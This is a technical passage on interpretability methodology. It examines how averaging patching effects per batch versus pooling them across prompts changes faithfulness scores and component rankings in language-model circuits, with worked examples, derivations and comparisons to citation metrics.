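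With activations outside each circuit replaced by averages, the circuits predicted the same name as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 in this test, computed from mean logit differences, but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Because errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, this circuit still agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts (own calculation). Averaging over the whole dataset would therefore hide the failure almost as much as excluding the errors.

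Circuits may agree less often with the model's errors because those errors are close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a prompt the model answered correctly and with about equally strong preference. For the 26-head circuit, agreement was 94.9% on the matched correct prompts and 14.8% on the errors, so close calls explain little of the difference there. They explain more on some other tasks. On a set of hard science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama-3.1 8B agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers overall, but with 46.7% of the matched ones. That is lower than its 54.9% agreement on errors.

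The errors that the circuit failed to reproduce depended partly on heads outside it. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 pairs of a head and a token position, the share of errors reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced only 17–41% of errors. Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given. Replacing that information with its equivalent from a prompt about a "snack" made the circuit choose the right name again in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Such heads could receive low patching scores if only correct prompts are used, because those prompts leave out the errors that the heads help to explain.

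Including errors in the search is not enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an automated search, the circuit's agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but its agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. They recommend reporting results for correct and incorrect prompts separately. Filtering out errors also removes far more data on harder tasks than on the indirect-object task. On their Python docstring task, it would discard more than a third of the dataset, because the small model they tested got 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong.

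## When the ranking of components changes

Many circuit searches keep only the highest-scoring components, so a change in the scores affects them only if it changes the order. Batch-averaged and pooled scores can rank two components in opposite orders. If all batch gaps are positive, this happens only when each component scores higher than the other in some batches.

### Dividing every score by the same number

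The pooled score divides every component's mean effect by the same D, so when D is positive, it ranks components in the same order as their raw mean effects in logits. If D were negative, the ranking by signed score would be reversed, but the ranking by absolute score would stay the same.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) detected heads using a threshold of two standard deviations from the mean effect. Dividing every score by the same number also does not change which heads this rule detects. If every score doubles, so do the mean and the standard deviation, and each head stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean. With an absolute cut-off such as 0.3, rescaling can change which heads are detected.

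Zhang and Nanda applied their rule to two kinds of corruption in the indirect-object task and detected different heads with each. Using the probability of the right name as the metric, they found one of the three name movers when they swapped the repeated name, and none when they added random noise to that name's input vector. But with noise they found one of the two heads that detect repeated names, which they didn't find with the swap. They didn't divide the probability effects by a gap, so normalization can't explain this disagreement.

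The batch average divides by a different gap in each batch, but it can still scale every component's score by the same factor. With batch gaps of 2 and 6, for example, it is 4/3 of the pooled score for any component that adds a fixed number of logits. If every component did this, a head with a pooled score of 0.25 would rise to 0.33 and pass a cut-off of 0.3, but the ranking would not change. The ranking changes only when components' effects depend on the gap in different ways.

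### Two heads that change places

The one head in the earlier two-batch example restored 1.4 logits of a 2-logit gap in the first batch and 1.8 logits of a 6-logit gap in the second. Suppose a second head restores 0.9 and 2.7 logits in the same batches.

| | Fraction in batch 1 (gap 2) | Fraction in batch 2 (gap 6) | Batch-averaged score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
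| Second head | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The first head ranks above the second in the batch average but below it in the pooled score. The second head restores more logits in total, 3.6 against 3.2, but the first restores more in the batch with the small gap. That batch has half the weight in the batch average and only a quarter in the pooled score.

Changing the gaps can change the pooled ranking even if every fraction stays the same. If batch 2 had a gap of 3.33 instead of 6, batch 1 would have a weight of 0.375 and the two heads would tie at 0.45. With an even smaller gap, the first head would rank higher. Waltman and colleagues criticised the ratio of sums in citation analysis for this reason. In their example of two subfields, rescaling the citations in one lowers a research group's score from 1.67 to 1.33 but raises another group's from 1.53 to 1.87, so the groups change places.

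In patching, this dependence is less clearly a fault, because a researcher may want prompts with a strong response to count for more.

### How close two components must be

The covariance identity gives a general condition for a reversal. Write δ_b = r_1b − r_2b for the first component's lead over the second in batch b, measured as a recovery fraction. Applying the identity to each component and subtracting gives

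(A_1 − A_2) − (P_1 − P_2) = −Cov_b(δ_b, D_b) / D.

In a reversal, the two leads on the left have opposite signs, so their sizes add up. The covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and therefore a reversal requires (own derivation)

|A_1 − A_2| + |P_1 − P_2| ≤ SD_b(δ_b) × CV_b(D_b).

In particular, if |P_1 − P_2| exceeds the right-hand side, the batch average must rank the two components in the same order as the pooled scores. For the two heads above, the per-batch leads are 0.25 and −0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the gaps have a coefficient of variation of 0.5. The limit is therefore 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, which equals the sum of the sizes of the pooled and batch-averaged leads, 0.05 each.

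The condition uses the spread of the difference between the components, which can be much smaller than the spread of either one. Suppose each head's fraction has a standard deviation of 0.10 across batches and the gaps have a coefficient of variation of 0.1. If the two heads' fractions are uncorrelated, their ranking can reverse only if their pooled scores are within 0.014 of each other. If the fractions have a correlation of 0.9 because they tend to be high in the same batches, the limit falls to 0.0045.

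A researcher who saved only the pooled scores and the batch gaps can use a rougher test. If two components have no negative effects in any batch, their order can change only if the ratio of the larger pooled score to the smaller is below the ratio of the largest batch gap to the smallest (own derivation). This holds because A_c / P_c lies between D divided by the largest batch gap and D divided by the smallest. With gaps of 2 and 6, a component with more than three times another's pooled score must also rank above it in the batch average.

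The limits are much tighter if effects follow the straight-line model with a non-negative intercept and slope. The batch average then lies between the pooled score and the pooled score multiplied by D × mean_b(1/D_b), so two components can change places only if the ratio of their pooled scores is below this factor. The table gives the factor for gaps like those in the running example (own calculations). The shuffled rows assume a large dataset and gamma-distributed gaps with a coefficient of variation of 0.5, and apply to the average over shuffles. The last row uses the two templates with mean gaps of 2 and 4.

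| Batches | Largest ratio of pooled scores that can reverse |
|---|---|
| One prompt each | 1.333 |
| Shuffled, 8 prompts | 1.032 |
| Shuffled, 32 prompts | 1.008 |
| Shuffled, 128 prompts | 1.002 |
| One template each, large batches | 1.125 |

With shuffled batches of 32, batch averaging could rank a head with a pooled score of 0.400 above one with 0.403, but not above one with 0.410. The standard error of each score in that example was about 0.009 with 1,024 prompts. Comparing two heads on the same prompts is more precise if their errors are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.9 and equal error variances, the standard error of the difference is about 0.004. This is larger than the 0.003 gap between the first two heads, so the dataset could not reliably separate them even with pooled scores.

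Reversals can be much larger when templates engage different circuits, because a head's effect may then fall as the gap rises. The two heads that each restored 60% of the gap in only one template tied in the batch average, although their pooled scores were 0.20 and 0.40. If the head with the lower pooled score had restored 62% instead, it would have scored higher in the batch average (0.31 to 0.30) but still lower in the pooled score (0.21 to 0.40).

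### A component that leads in every batch

If one component has the larger recovery fraction in every batch and all batch gaps are positive, the two scores must agree on the order. The proof (own derivation) follows from writing each lead as a weighted average of the batch leads:

- A_1 − A_2 = Σ_b (1/B) × δ_b
- P_1 − P_2 = Σ_b w_b × δ_b, where w_b = D_b / (Σ_b D_b)

Every δ_b and every weight is positive, so both sums are positive. The same is true of any other average with positive weights, such as one that weights batches by size.

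One can check the condition without normalizing. Both components have the same gap in a given batch, so as long as that gap is positive, the component with the larger fraction also has the larger patching effect in logits. If one component has the larger effect on every prompt, it therefore ranks above the other in every batch with a positive gap, regardless of the batch's size or composition.

The scores can agree even when the check fails, because a head that clearly leads on average can fall behind in some small batches by chance. If a head's lead within a batch is normally distributed with a mean of two standard deviations, the head has a 97.7% chance of leading in any one batch, but only about a 48% chance of leading in all of 32 independent batches (own calculation).

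Rankings by absolute score need a stricter condition. For example, one head might restore 0.5 of the gap in the first batch and −0.5 in the second, while another restores 0.4 in both. The first head has the larger absolute fraction in each batch. But if the gaps are 2 and 6, its batch average is 0 and its pooled score is −0.25, so it ranks below the other head under both methods. The proof applies to absolute scores only if the component with the larger absolute fraction has the same sign in every batch.

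With geometric means, the order of averaging and dividing would not matter. The geometric mean of B positive numbers is the B-th root of their product, and Egghe's *Averages of ratios compared to ratios of averages* repeats a short proof that the geometric mean of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means. For the first head in the two-head example, √(0.7 × 0.3) and √(1.4 × 1.8) / √(2 × 6) are both 0.458, and for the second head both calculations give 0.450. But a single zero effect makes the mean zero, and negative effects can leave it undefined, so geometric means are unsuitable for circuits with components such as the negative name movers.

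Negative gaps make the batch average and the pooled score disagree. In this invented example, head X has the larger fraction in both batches, but the second batch has a negative gap.

| | Fraction in batch 1 (gap 3) | Fraction in batch 2 (gap −1) | Batch-averaged score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head X | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Head Y | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In batch 2, a larger fraction means a larger push away from the right answer. Head X lowers the logit difference by 0.9, and head Y lowers it by only 0.2. The pooled score gives this batch a weight of −1/2, so X's larger fraction counts against X, whereas the batch average counts it in X's favour. Wu and colleagues very rarely found negative gaps on single prompts, so batches with negative mean gaps should be even rarer on tasks like theirs.

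### Comparing models or corruption methods

A component can lead in every group and still trail in the combined result if the two sides of the comparison weight the groups differently. This is Simpson's paradox. It cannot happen between two components tested in the same model on the same prompts when all gaps are positive, because both components then have the same positive weights. The ranking can reverse in comparisons across models or ways of corrupting the prompts, because the gaps, and therefore the weights, can differ.

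The next example uses invented numbers to compare the head that does a certain job in model 1 with its counterpart in model 2. Both models process the same two templates, with one template per batch and equal numbers of prompts.

| | Template A: gap | Template A: fraction | Template B: gap | Template B: fraction | Batch-averaged score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
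| Model 2 | 6 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The head in model 2 restores a larger share of the gap than the head in model 1 in both templates, but its pooled score is lower. This is because most of model 1's total gap is in template B, where both heads restore a large share of it, while most of model 2's is in template A.

The batch average avoids the reversal here because it gives each template half the weight in both models. Shuffling the prompts removes this advantage because each large batch then contains both templates. The batch averages move close to the pooled scores, and model 1 scores higher by either measure. To compare models on equal terms, a researcher has to fix the template weights instead of relying on the loader.

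The same reversal can occur when one head in one model is tested with two kinds of corruption, but only if the gap changes by different proportions in different batches. Halving every gap wouldn't cause a reversal, because each batch's share of the total would stay the same.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a duplicated name by 1. In the sentence about John and Mary, "John" is duplicated, so the component adds 1 to the clean logit difference. If the corruption makes "Mary" the repeated name, the component subtracts 1 instead, so restoring its clean output adds 2. If the corruption uses a third name, no name is duplicated, so restoring the output adds only 1. With typical gaps of 6 and 3 between the clean and corrupted logit differences, the recovery fraction is a third in both cases (own derivation, ignoring effects on later components).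 If the third name halved the gap in one template but barely changed it in another, the pooled scores could differ even though the component worked in the same way.

Some differences between corruption methods don't come from the denominator. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring groups of adjacent MLP layers gave a peak effect two to five times as large with added noise as with swapped words. The peak was smaller with swapped words whether they measured normalized logit differences or raw probabilities.

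### Core components against steady ones

If selective contribution scaling applies to patching effects, batch averaging should understate the effects of the core components and overstate those of the minor ones, as inferred earlier. Wu and colleagues did not test how the choice of average affects rankings.

An example with three hypothetical heads shows when such a bias changes the ranking. The core head's effect grows faster than the gap, while each of the other two heads adds the same number of logits in both batches.

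| | Effect at gap 1 | Effect at gap 5 | Batch-averaged score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core head | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Strong steady head | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Weak steady head | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The strong steady head overtakes the core head in the batch average because it restores more when the gap is small. The core head's advantage over the weak steady head shrinks from 6.5 times to about 3.2 times, but the core head stays ahead because it restores more in both batches.

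Selective scaling narrows the differences between scores but doesn't by itself reverse them. If the edges had the same order on every prompt, with positive contributions and gaps, each edge would score higher than those ranked below it in every batch, so both averages would give the same ranking.

There is some evidence that the ranking changes with the template. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues ranked every edge by its absolute score, then used a projection method to plot prompts with similar rankings close together. The prompts clustered by template or group of templates. Core and steady components are therefore more likely to swap ranks in a dataset that mixes templates than in one with a single template.

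For any set of edges that is necessary and sufficient to produce the output, the CEAP edge scores on a prompt add up to that prompt's gap. Their recovery fractions therefore add up to 1 in every batch, and so do their batch-averaged scores and their pooled scores (own derivation). If batch averaging raises the total score of the steady edges in such a set above their pooled total, it lowers the total for the other edges by the same amount. Exact patching effects need not add up in this way, because components can be redundant or depend on one another.

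### What happened to citation rankings

In an empirical companion to their theoretical paper, Waltman and colleagues ranked research units by citation scores, using both the ratio of sums and the mean of ratios. The Spearman correlation, which measures agreement in rank order, was 0.89 for 158 Dutch chemistry research groups, 0.95 for 8,423 journals, 0.98 for 365 universities and 0.99 for 58 countries. The research groups, which averaged only 131 publications, changed rank the most, and small denominators caused many of the large changes in score. Leaving out publications less than a year old, which have very low expected citations, raised the groups' correlation to 0.95. Even among countries, some with similar scores changed places. Ireland fell from sixth to ninth, although its score fell only from 1.23 to 1.20.

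*Averages of ratios vs. ratios of averages* (Larivière and Gingras, 2011) compared the average of ratios with the ratio of averages for 14,379 Canadian professors and their departments, and for institutions and countries worldwide. The two were strongly related at all four levels, but the differences were statistically significant and depended strongly on the number of papers. A large change in one score need not alter the order. *Normalization, CWTS indicators, and the Leiden Rankings* (Leydesdorff and Opthof, 2010) scored seven researchers against the journals they published in. One researcher's score was 1.00 by one method and 1.50 by the other, yet the rank correlation was above 0.99. But Egghe warns that rankings can differ greatly even though the two averages usually have similar values. These comparisons are a more severe test of agreement than a typical patching run, because they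 average the ratios of single publications, which corresponds to batches of one prompt, and because each research unit has its own set of denominators, which makes full Simpson reversals possible.

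## Whether conclusions about circuits change

Switching from one average to the other has changed the faithfulness score of a published circuit. It may also change which components researchers include in a circuit, but the evidence for that is indirect because it comes from experiments that altered other parts of the search.

### One circuit, two percentages

The published circuit is the 26-head indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. In 2024, Miller and colleagues varied details of the test to see how much the score changed. The original 87% is a pooled score with zero as the baseline, so its denominator is the full model's logit difference.

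The circuit scored substantially higher when Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages. They show these averages in a chart but don't state a number.

When the per-prompt average is above the pooled score, the covariance identity implies that the circuit tends to recover a larger percentage on prompts where the full model's logit difference is small. A few extreme prompts can be enough to produce this pattern, and Miller and colleagues found several with recoveries of tens of thousands of percent. In a dataset of 1,000 prompts, one recovery of 20,000% adds 20 percentage points to the per-prompt average (own calculation) but barely changes the pooled score if the full model's logit difference on that prompt is close to zero.

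The other prompts also varied widely, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) that reached 50 percentage points. A handful of near-zero denominators can explain the extreme values but not this spread. In a blog post on the paper, Miller and colleagues add that few prompts had a recovery close to 100%. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Whichever way one averages, prompts far above 100% can offset others below 0% and produce a good average.

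The same post calls the per-prompt average the "more natural" metric and gives an invented example in which the pooled score is a billion, although every prompt's own ratio is 1 or −1. In the example, the full model's logit difference is 1 on about half the prompts and −1 on the rest, with a mean of one billionth, while the circuit's is always 1. A near-zero mean can't explain the result for the indirect-object circuit, because GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name, so its mean logit difference is far from zero.

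Miller and colleagues also found systematically higher recovery on BABA prompts, where the answer is the second name in the sentence, than on ABBA prompts, where it is the first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". If a loader kept the two formats in separate batches, the batches would have different recovery fractions. As with other templates, the batch-averaged score would then differ from the pooled score only if the full model's logit difference also differed between the formats.

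### Ablation means can depend on the batch too

To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with a mean over about seven sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences. According to their post, about four sentences were enough to reproduce the 87%. They hypothesize that a mean over a few sentences still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, whereas a mean over many only removes the information about names.

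Batching can also affect faithfulness through the ablation means, even with a fixed baseline. If a script computes these means from the current batch, the batch size changes the ablated activations and therefore the numerator of the score. The indirect-object dataset has 15 templates, so a mixed batch of 64 prompts would have only about four per template (own calculation). Larger batches would then tend to give higher faithfulness even with the same denominator. This doesn't happen if the means come from one separate dataset, or if each prompt takes its replacement activations from its own corrupted partner.

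Other details of the test also changed the score. Ablating connections outside the circuit, instead of heads, raised average recovery to nearly 150%. Using activations from single corrupted sentences instead of means lowered recovery. Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those outside the circuit's specification, also lowered it.

Some circuit scores involve no ratio but still depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. They measured the share of prompts on which the correct sport had the highest logit. This share does not depend on how the prompts are split into equal batches, but it fell to zero when they ablated with activations from prompts about other athletes instead of mean activations. Agreeing on one way to average would therefore remove only one of several reasons why faithfulness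 scores differ.

### A different score for the same heads

Miller and colleagues compared averages on a finished circuit. They showed that faithfulness scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same average, and that a fixed threshold can be easier to reach with one average than with the other. Hanna and colleagues, for example, aimed for a faithfulness of at least 0.85, which a pooled score of 0.87 only just exceeds.

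Wang and colleagues found the circuit by patching paths between components and calculated the 87% afterwards as a check, so the comparison doesn't show that they would have chosen different heads. To learn whether the average affects the choice of heads, one would have to score every head both ways and compare the rankings.

Miller and colleagues argue that a different methodology might have led to a different circuit. Their clearest evidence concerns the type of ablation and comes from tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. One program calculates the fraction of characters so far that are x's. In that model, the edge from the input to one attention head supplies only the position of each token. Overwriting this edge with zeros destroys the position, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but overwriting it with its value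 from another input leaves the position unchanged, so the edge is unnecessary.

Earlier work defined the correct circuit using the first kind of ablation but searched for it using the second. When Miller and colleagues used the second kind for both and made all three search algorithms score edges directly, every algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly. They did not run a similar experiment on the order of averaging.

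Some conclusions about a circuit don't depend on averaged scores. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, count how often a circuit does better at the task than the full model. If the two are equivalent, each should do better on about half the prompts. The test uses only the sign of the difference on each prompt, so it has no denominator and batching doesn't affect it. The indirect-object circuit failed this test. It also failed a test of whether removing the circuit leaves the rest of the model with no information relevant to the task, and another of whether every edge in the circuit is needed.

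### How easily edges cross a cut-off

Studies of circuit stability give indirect evidence about rankings. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of corrupting each edge in GPT-2 small, separately for every prompt. They scored each edge by the change in the metric, without dividing by a gap. An edge's score typically had a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of about 0.5. For gradient estimates from edge attribution patching, the coefficient often exceeded 1.

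The paper is inconsistent about which task these numbers describe. Its main text names indirect object identification, but the caption of the corresponding figure names the year-comparison task, in which the model completes a range such as "from the year 1352 to the year 13". The value of 0.5 probably refers to year comparison, because an appendix contains a similar figure for indirect objects and the limitations section mentions exact scores for both tasks.

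With a coefficient of variation of 0.5, an edge's mean score over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of its value, and with a coefficient of 1, the standard error is 10% (own calculations). Edges whose scores differ by less than this can easily swap ranks in a new sample. But this variation alone doesn't determine the difference between batch-averaged and pooled scores. For example, if an edge always restores 30% of the gap and the gaps have a coefficient of 0.5, the edge's effects also have a coefficient of 0.5, but its batch-averaged and pooled scores are both 30%.

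Méloux and colleagues then tested how much whole circuits change. For each model and task, they resampled the original dataset with replacement 100 times (bootstrapping) and repeated the search with EAP-IG each time. The mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges (own calculation).

The overlap ranged from 0.33 for year comparison in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to 1.00 for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the standard settings selected a single edge. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, it was 0.67. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their table, only the single-edge case reached 0.8.

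A bootstrap sample changes the weights of the original prompts. Some prompts count two or three times, and about 37% don't count at all. Batch averaging also changes the weights, because it divides each prompt's effect by its batch's gap. The table compares the spread of the weights after scaling them to an average of 1. The batch rows use the gamma-distributed gaps of the running example, with a coefficient of variation of 0.5 (own calculations).

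| Source of the weights | Standard deviation of the weights |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 1.00 |
| Batches of one prompt | 0.71 |
| Shuffled batches of 8 | 0.18 |
| Shuffled batches of 32 | 0.09 |

Large shuffled batches therefore change the prompts' weights much less than a bootstrap does. But bootstrap weights are random, so their effect on an average shrinks as the dataset grows. Batch averaging always gives more weight to prompts in batches with small gaps, and adding prompts doesn't remove that effect. So the bootstrap results don't set an upper limit on how much batch averaging could change a circuit.

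### Replacing the sum with the median

Méloux and colleagues also changed how they combined an edge's scores across prompts. They usually add the scores, which gives the same ranking as taking the mean. They also tried the median, which is not affected by how extreme the largest and smallest scores are.

They highlight a case in which the Jaccard index fell to 0.086, for year comparison in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. That case combines two changes, because they also switched from mean activations to corrupted ones. The index compares each circuit with a reference circuit derived from all seven settings they tried. With corrupted activations throughout, the index is 0.571 for the sum and 0.086 for the median.

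The published circuit sizes and overlaps let us calculate how many edges the sum and median circuits share when nothing else changes (own calculations).

| Model and task | Edges with sum | Edges with median | Shared edges | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect objects | 7 | 11 | 5 | 0.38 |
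| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 26 | 24 | 24 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect objects | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 25 | 21 | 21 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, year comparison | 16 | 10 | at most 3 | at most 0.13 |

Using the median instead of the sum made no difference in GPT-2 small but replaced most of the edges in two of the Llama circuits. But in every row, the sum and median circuits had the same error to two decimal places. Error here is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the edges changed a great deal, but both circuits had an error of 0.69, so neither reproduced the model well.

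In a broader test on the year-comparison task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 in at least 30% of the circuits, and only seven in more than 80%. Most of the selected edges therefore depended on the settings.

### Noise in the edge scores

Some of this instability comes from how researchers estimate each edge's score rather than how they average over prompts. Wu and colleagues took four subsets of 1,000 prompts from datasets of about 10,000, used each to search for a circuit, and compared the six possible pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each template, on three tasks and four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits from their CEAP method overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

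Both methods gave every prompt equal weight, so the improvement came from better edge scores. However, more stable circuits were not consistently more faithful. CEAP reached low unfaithfulness with fewer edges on most agreement templates in GPT-2 XL, but the results for the other two tasks were inconclusive.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Méloux and colleagues divided edge scores by a gap before averaging. Without this division, the mean score over equal-sized batches is the same for every batch size, so these experiments have no batch-size effect to measure. They do show how many edges are close enough to a cut-off that a small change in scores would move them across it.

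An edge's score can also change sign from one sample of prompts to another. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples. Scores were positive in some samples and negative in others for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, and for 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions. Both figures exclude edges with a mean score of almost exactly zero.

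If all gaps are positive, the batch-averaged and pooled scores can have opposite signs only for components whose effect changes sign between batches. For example, if an edge restores 0.6 logits in a batch with a gap of 2 and removes 0.9 logits in a batch with a gap of 6, its fractions are 0.30 and −0.15. Its batch-averaged score is then 0.075, but its pooled score is −0.3 / 8 = −0.0375. A search that keeps only edges with positive scores would include this edge if it used the batch-averaged score and exclude it if it used the pooled score.

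### Benchmark scores inherit the choice

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues summarises a circuit-finding method's faithfulness curve in two numbers. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the curve lies from 1, and lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. MIB ranks edges by absolute score for CMD and by signed score for CPR, as Nikankin and colleagues explain.

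The choice of average can affect both the edge scores that determine each circuit and the faithfulness of the finished circuits. Each point on the faithfulness curve is a ratio, and MIB's formula does not specify whether to average before or after dividing.

The results for single components extend to CPR. An area is a weighted sum of the faithfulness values at different circuit sizes, and all circuits share the same gap within a batch. Batch averaging therefore gives the plain mean of the batches' areas, whereas pooling weights each batch's area by its share of the total gap (own derivation). Two methods therefore swap ranks under the same condition as two components. This invented example compares methods X and Y on fixed sets of circuits.

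| | CPR in batch 1 (gap 2) | CPR in batch 2 (gap 6) | Batch-averaged CPR | Pooled CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.750 |
| Method Y | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 |

Method X ranks above method Y with batch averaging but below it with pooling. If faithfulness never exceeds 1 and the curve covers every circuit size from no edges to all edges, CMD equals 1 minus CPR, so the CMD ranking reverses too.

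CMD also depends on when the code takes the absolute value, as in the earlier example of two batches with faithfulness 0.9 and 1.1. Taking it within each batch can raise CMD but never lower it. Faithfulness values above 1 are common. Nikankin and colleagues report CPR scores from about 1.1 to 5.7, which is possible only if some circuits have a larger effect than the full model.

The margins between methods can be small enough for the choice of average to matter. On the public test set for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Nikankin and colleagues raised CPR from 2.490 to 2.506 by combining bootstrapping with a better search. If the batch gaps had a coefficient of variation of 0.1, switching averages could reverse this lead of 0.016 only if the lead had a standard deviation of at least 0.16 across batches, or about 6% of either score (own calculation). Benchmark tables don't include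 this standard deviation, so readers can't rule out a reversal.

Even if batch averaging moved edges across a cut-off, its effect on a benchmark would be hard to predict. Nikankin and colleagues kept only edges whose scores were consistently positive or consistently negative across ten bootstrap samples. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, this improved CPR on the validation set from 2.93 to 3.19 but worsened CMD from 0.041 to 0.097. They also replaced the greedy search with an exact optimization, which found circuits with much higher total edge scores. Faithfulness improved only modestly, which they take as a sign that the edge scores don't closely match the edges' true importance.

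### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare batch-averaged and pooled rankings of components from the same patching runs. Miller and colleagues compared the per-prompt average with the pooled score, the two extremes of batch size, but only for the faithfulness of a complete circuit. Wu and colleagues define both versions of unfaithfulness for a dataset and point out that the usual edge search, which adds up raw scores, matches the pooled version. They mention that dividing each prompt's metric by its own gap would make the search match the per-prompt version, but they report no circuits found that way.

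The missing comparison would need little new computation. Méloux and colleagues have already computed the exact effect of every edge on every prompt for two tasks in GPT-2 small. The comparison also needs each prompt's baseline gap, which takes only a clean and a corrupted run. One could then compute both rankings at any batch size and count the edges that are above a cut-off in one ranking but not the other.

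## Which average to report, and how to compute it

Until someone makes that comparison, researchers have to choose the average that fits their question. The pooled score gives the share of the total behaviour that a component restores across the dataset. The per-prompt average gives the share it restores on a typical prompt, counting every prompt equally however small its gap.

### The case for pooling

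In an appendix on faithfulness, Wu and colleagues argue for pooling, partly because it is consistent with the search that produced the circuit. Most searches score an edge by summing its raw scores over all prompts. Because gradients add, this total equals the score the edge would get if the prompts' metrics were first summed into a single metric. The search therefore looks for edges that account for the model's total behaviour, and pooled faithfulness tests the circuit against the same total.

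This argument supports matching the test to the search, but one could also change the search to match the test. Wu and colleagues concede that a search could divide each prompt's metric by that prompt's gap, treating the gap as a constant when computing gradients. This would bring the edge scores closer to the per-prompt version of faithfulness, but a prompt with a gap of 0.02 would get 25 times the weight of one with a gap of 0.50.

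Their other reason is that prompts on which the model shows little of the behaviour should not dominate the average. Suppose a circuit falls short of the model by 0.05 on each of those two prompts. Its unfaithfulness is 0.10 on the prompt with the larger gap and 2.50 on the other, so the average is 1.30. Pooling the prompts gives 0.10 / 0.52 = 0.19. Wu and colleagues had traced such extreme scores mainly to small denominators, so they prefer a measure that is less affected by these prompts.

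Their pooled formula adds up the errors before taking the absolute value, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the circuit overshoots by 0.05 on one prompt and falls short by 0.05 on the other, its pooled unfaithfulness is 0. Dividing the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute gaps gives 0.19 in both cases, which keeps the leniency but avoids the cancellation (own derivation).

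Pooling also gives more weight to prompts with larger gaps, which is questionable if the gaps are larger only because of the wording or the kind of corruption. If a dataset has several templates, one can compute a pooled score for each and average these scores with weights chosen in advance.

### The case for reporting single prompts

A circuit can have a good pooled score and still fail on some prompts, as Miller and colleagues found for the indirect-object circuit. Averaging the recovery fractions instead doesn't necessarily reveal these failures. This invented example compares two circuits on 100 prompts, each with a gap of 3 logits.

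| | Recovery on 80 prompts | Recovery on 20 prompts | Pooled score | Per-prompt average | Median | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Circuit B | 1.20 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.20 | −0.30 |

Circuit B pushes the answer the wrong way on a fifth of the prompts, but both averages are the same as for circuit A. The median and the 10th percentile differ between the circuits. The median is also robust to small gaps. If 99 prompts have a fraction of 0.40 and one has a fraction of 50, the median is still 0.40. But the median misses effects that occur on a minority of prompts. A head that restores the whole gap on 30 of 100 prompts and none of it on the rest has a median of 0, so a paper should show several percentiles or the full distribution.

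A scatter plot can show each prompt as a point, with its gap on the horizontal axis and its patching effect on the vertical. The slope of a line from the origin to any point is that prompt's recovery fraction, and the slope of the line to the mean point is the pooled score. A prompt with a recovery fraction of 50 because of its tiny gap appears as a point close to the vertical axis. The plot also shows whether the effects follow a line through the origin, in which case the two averages nearly agree.

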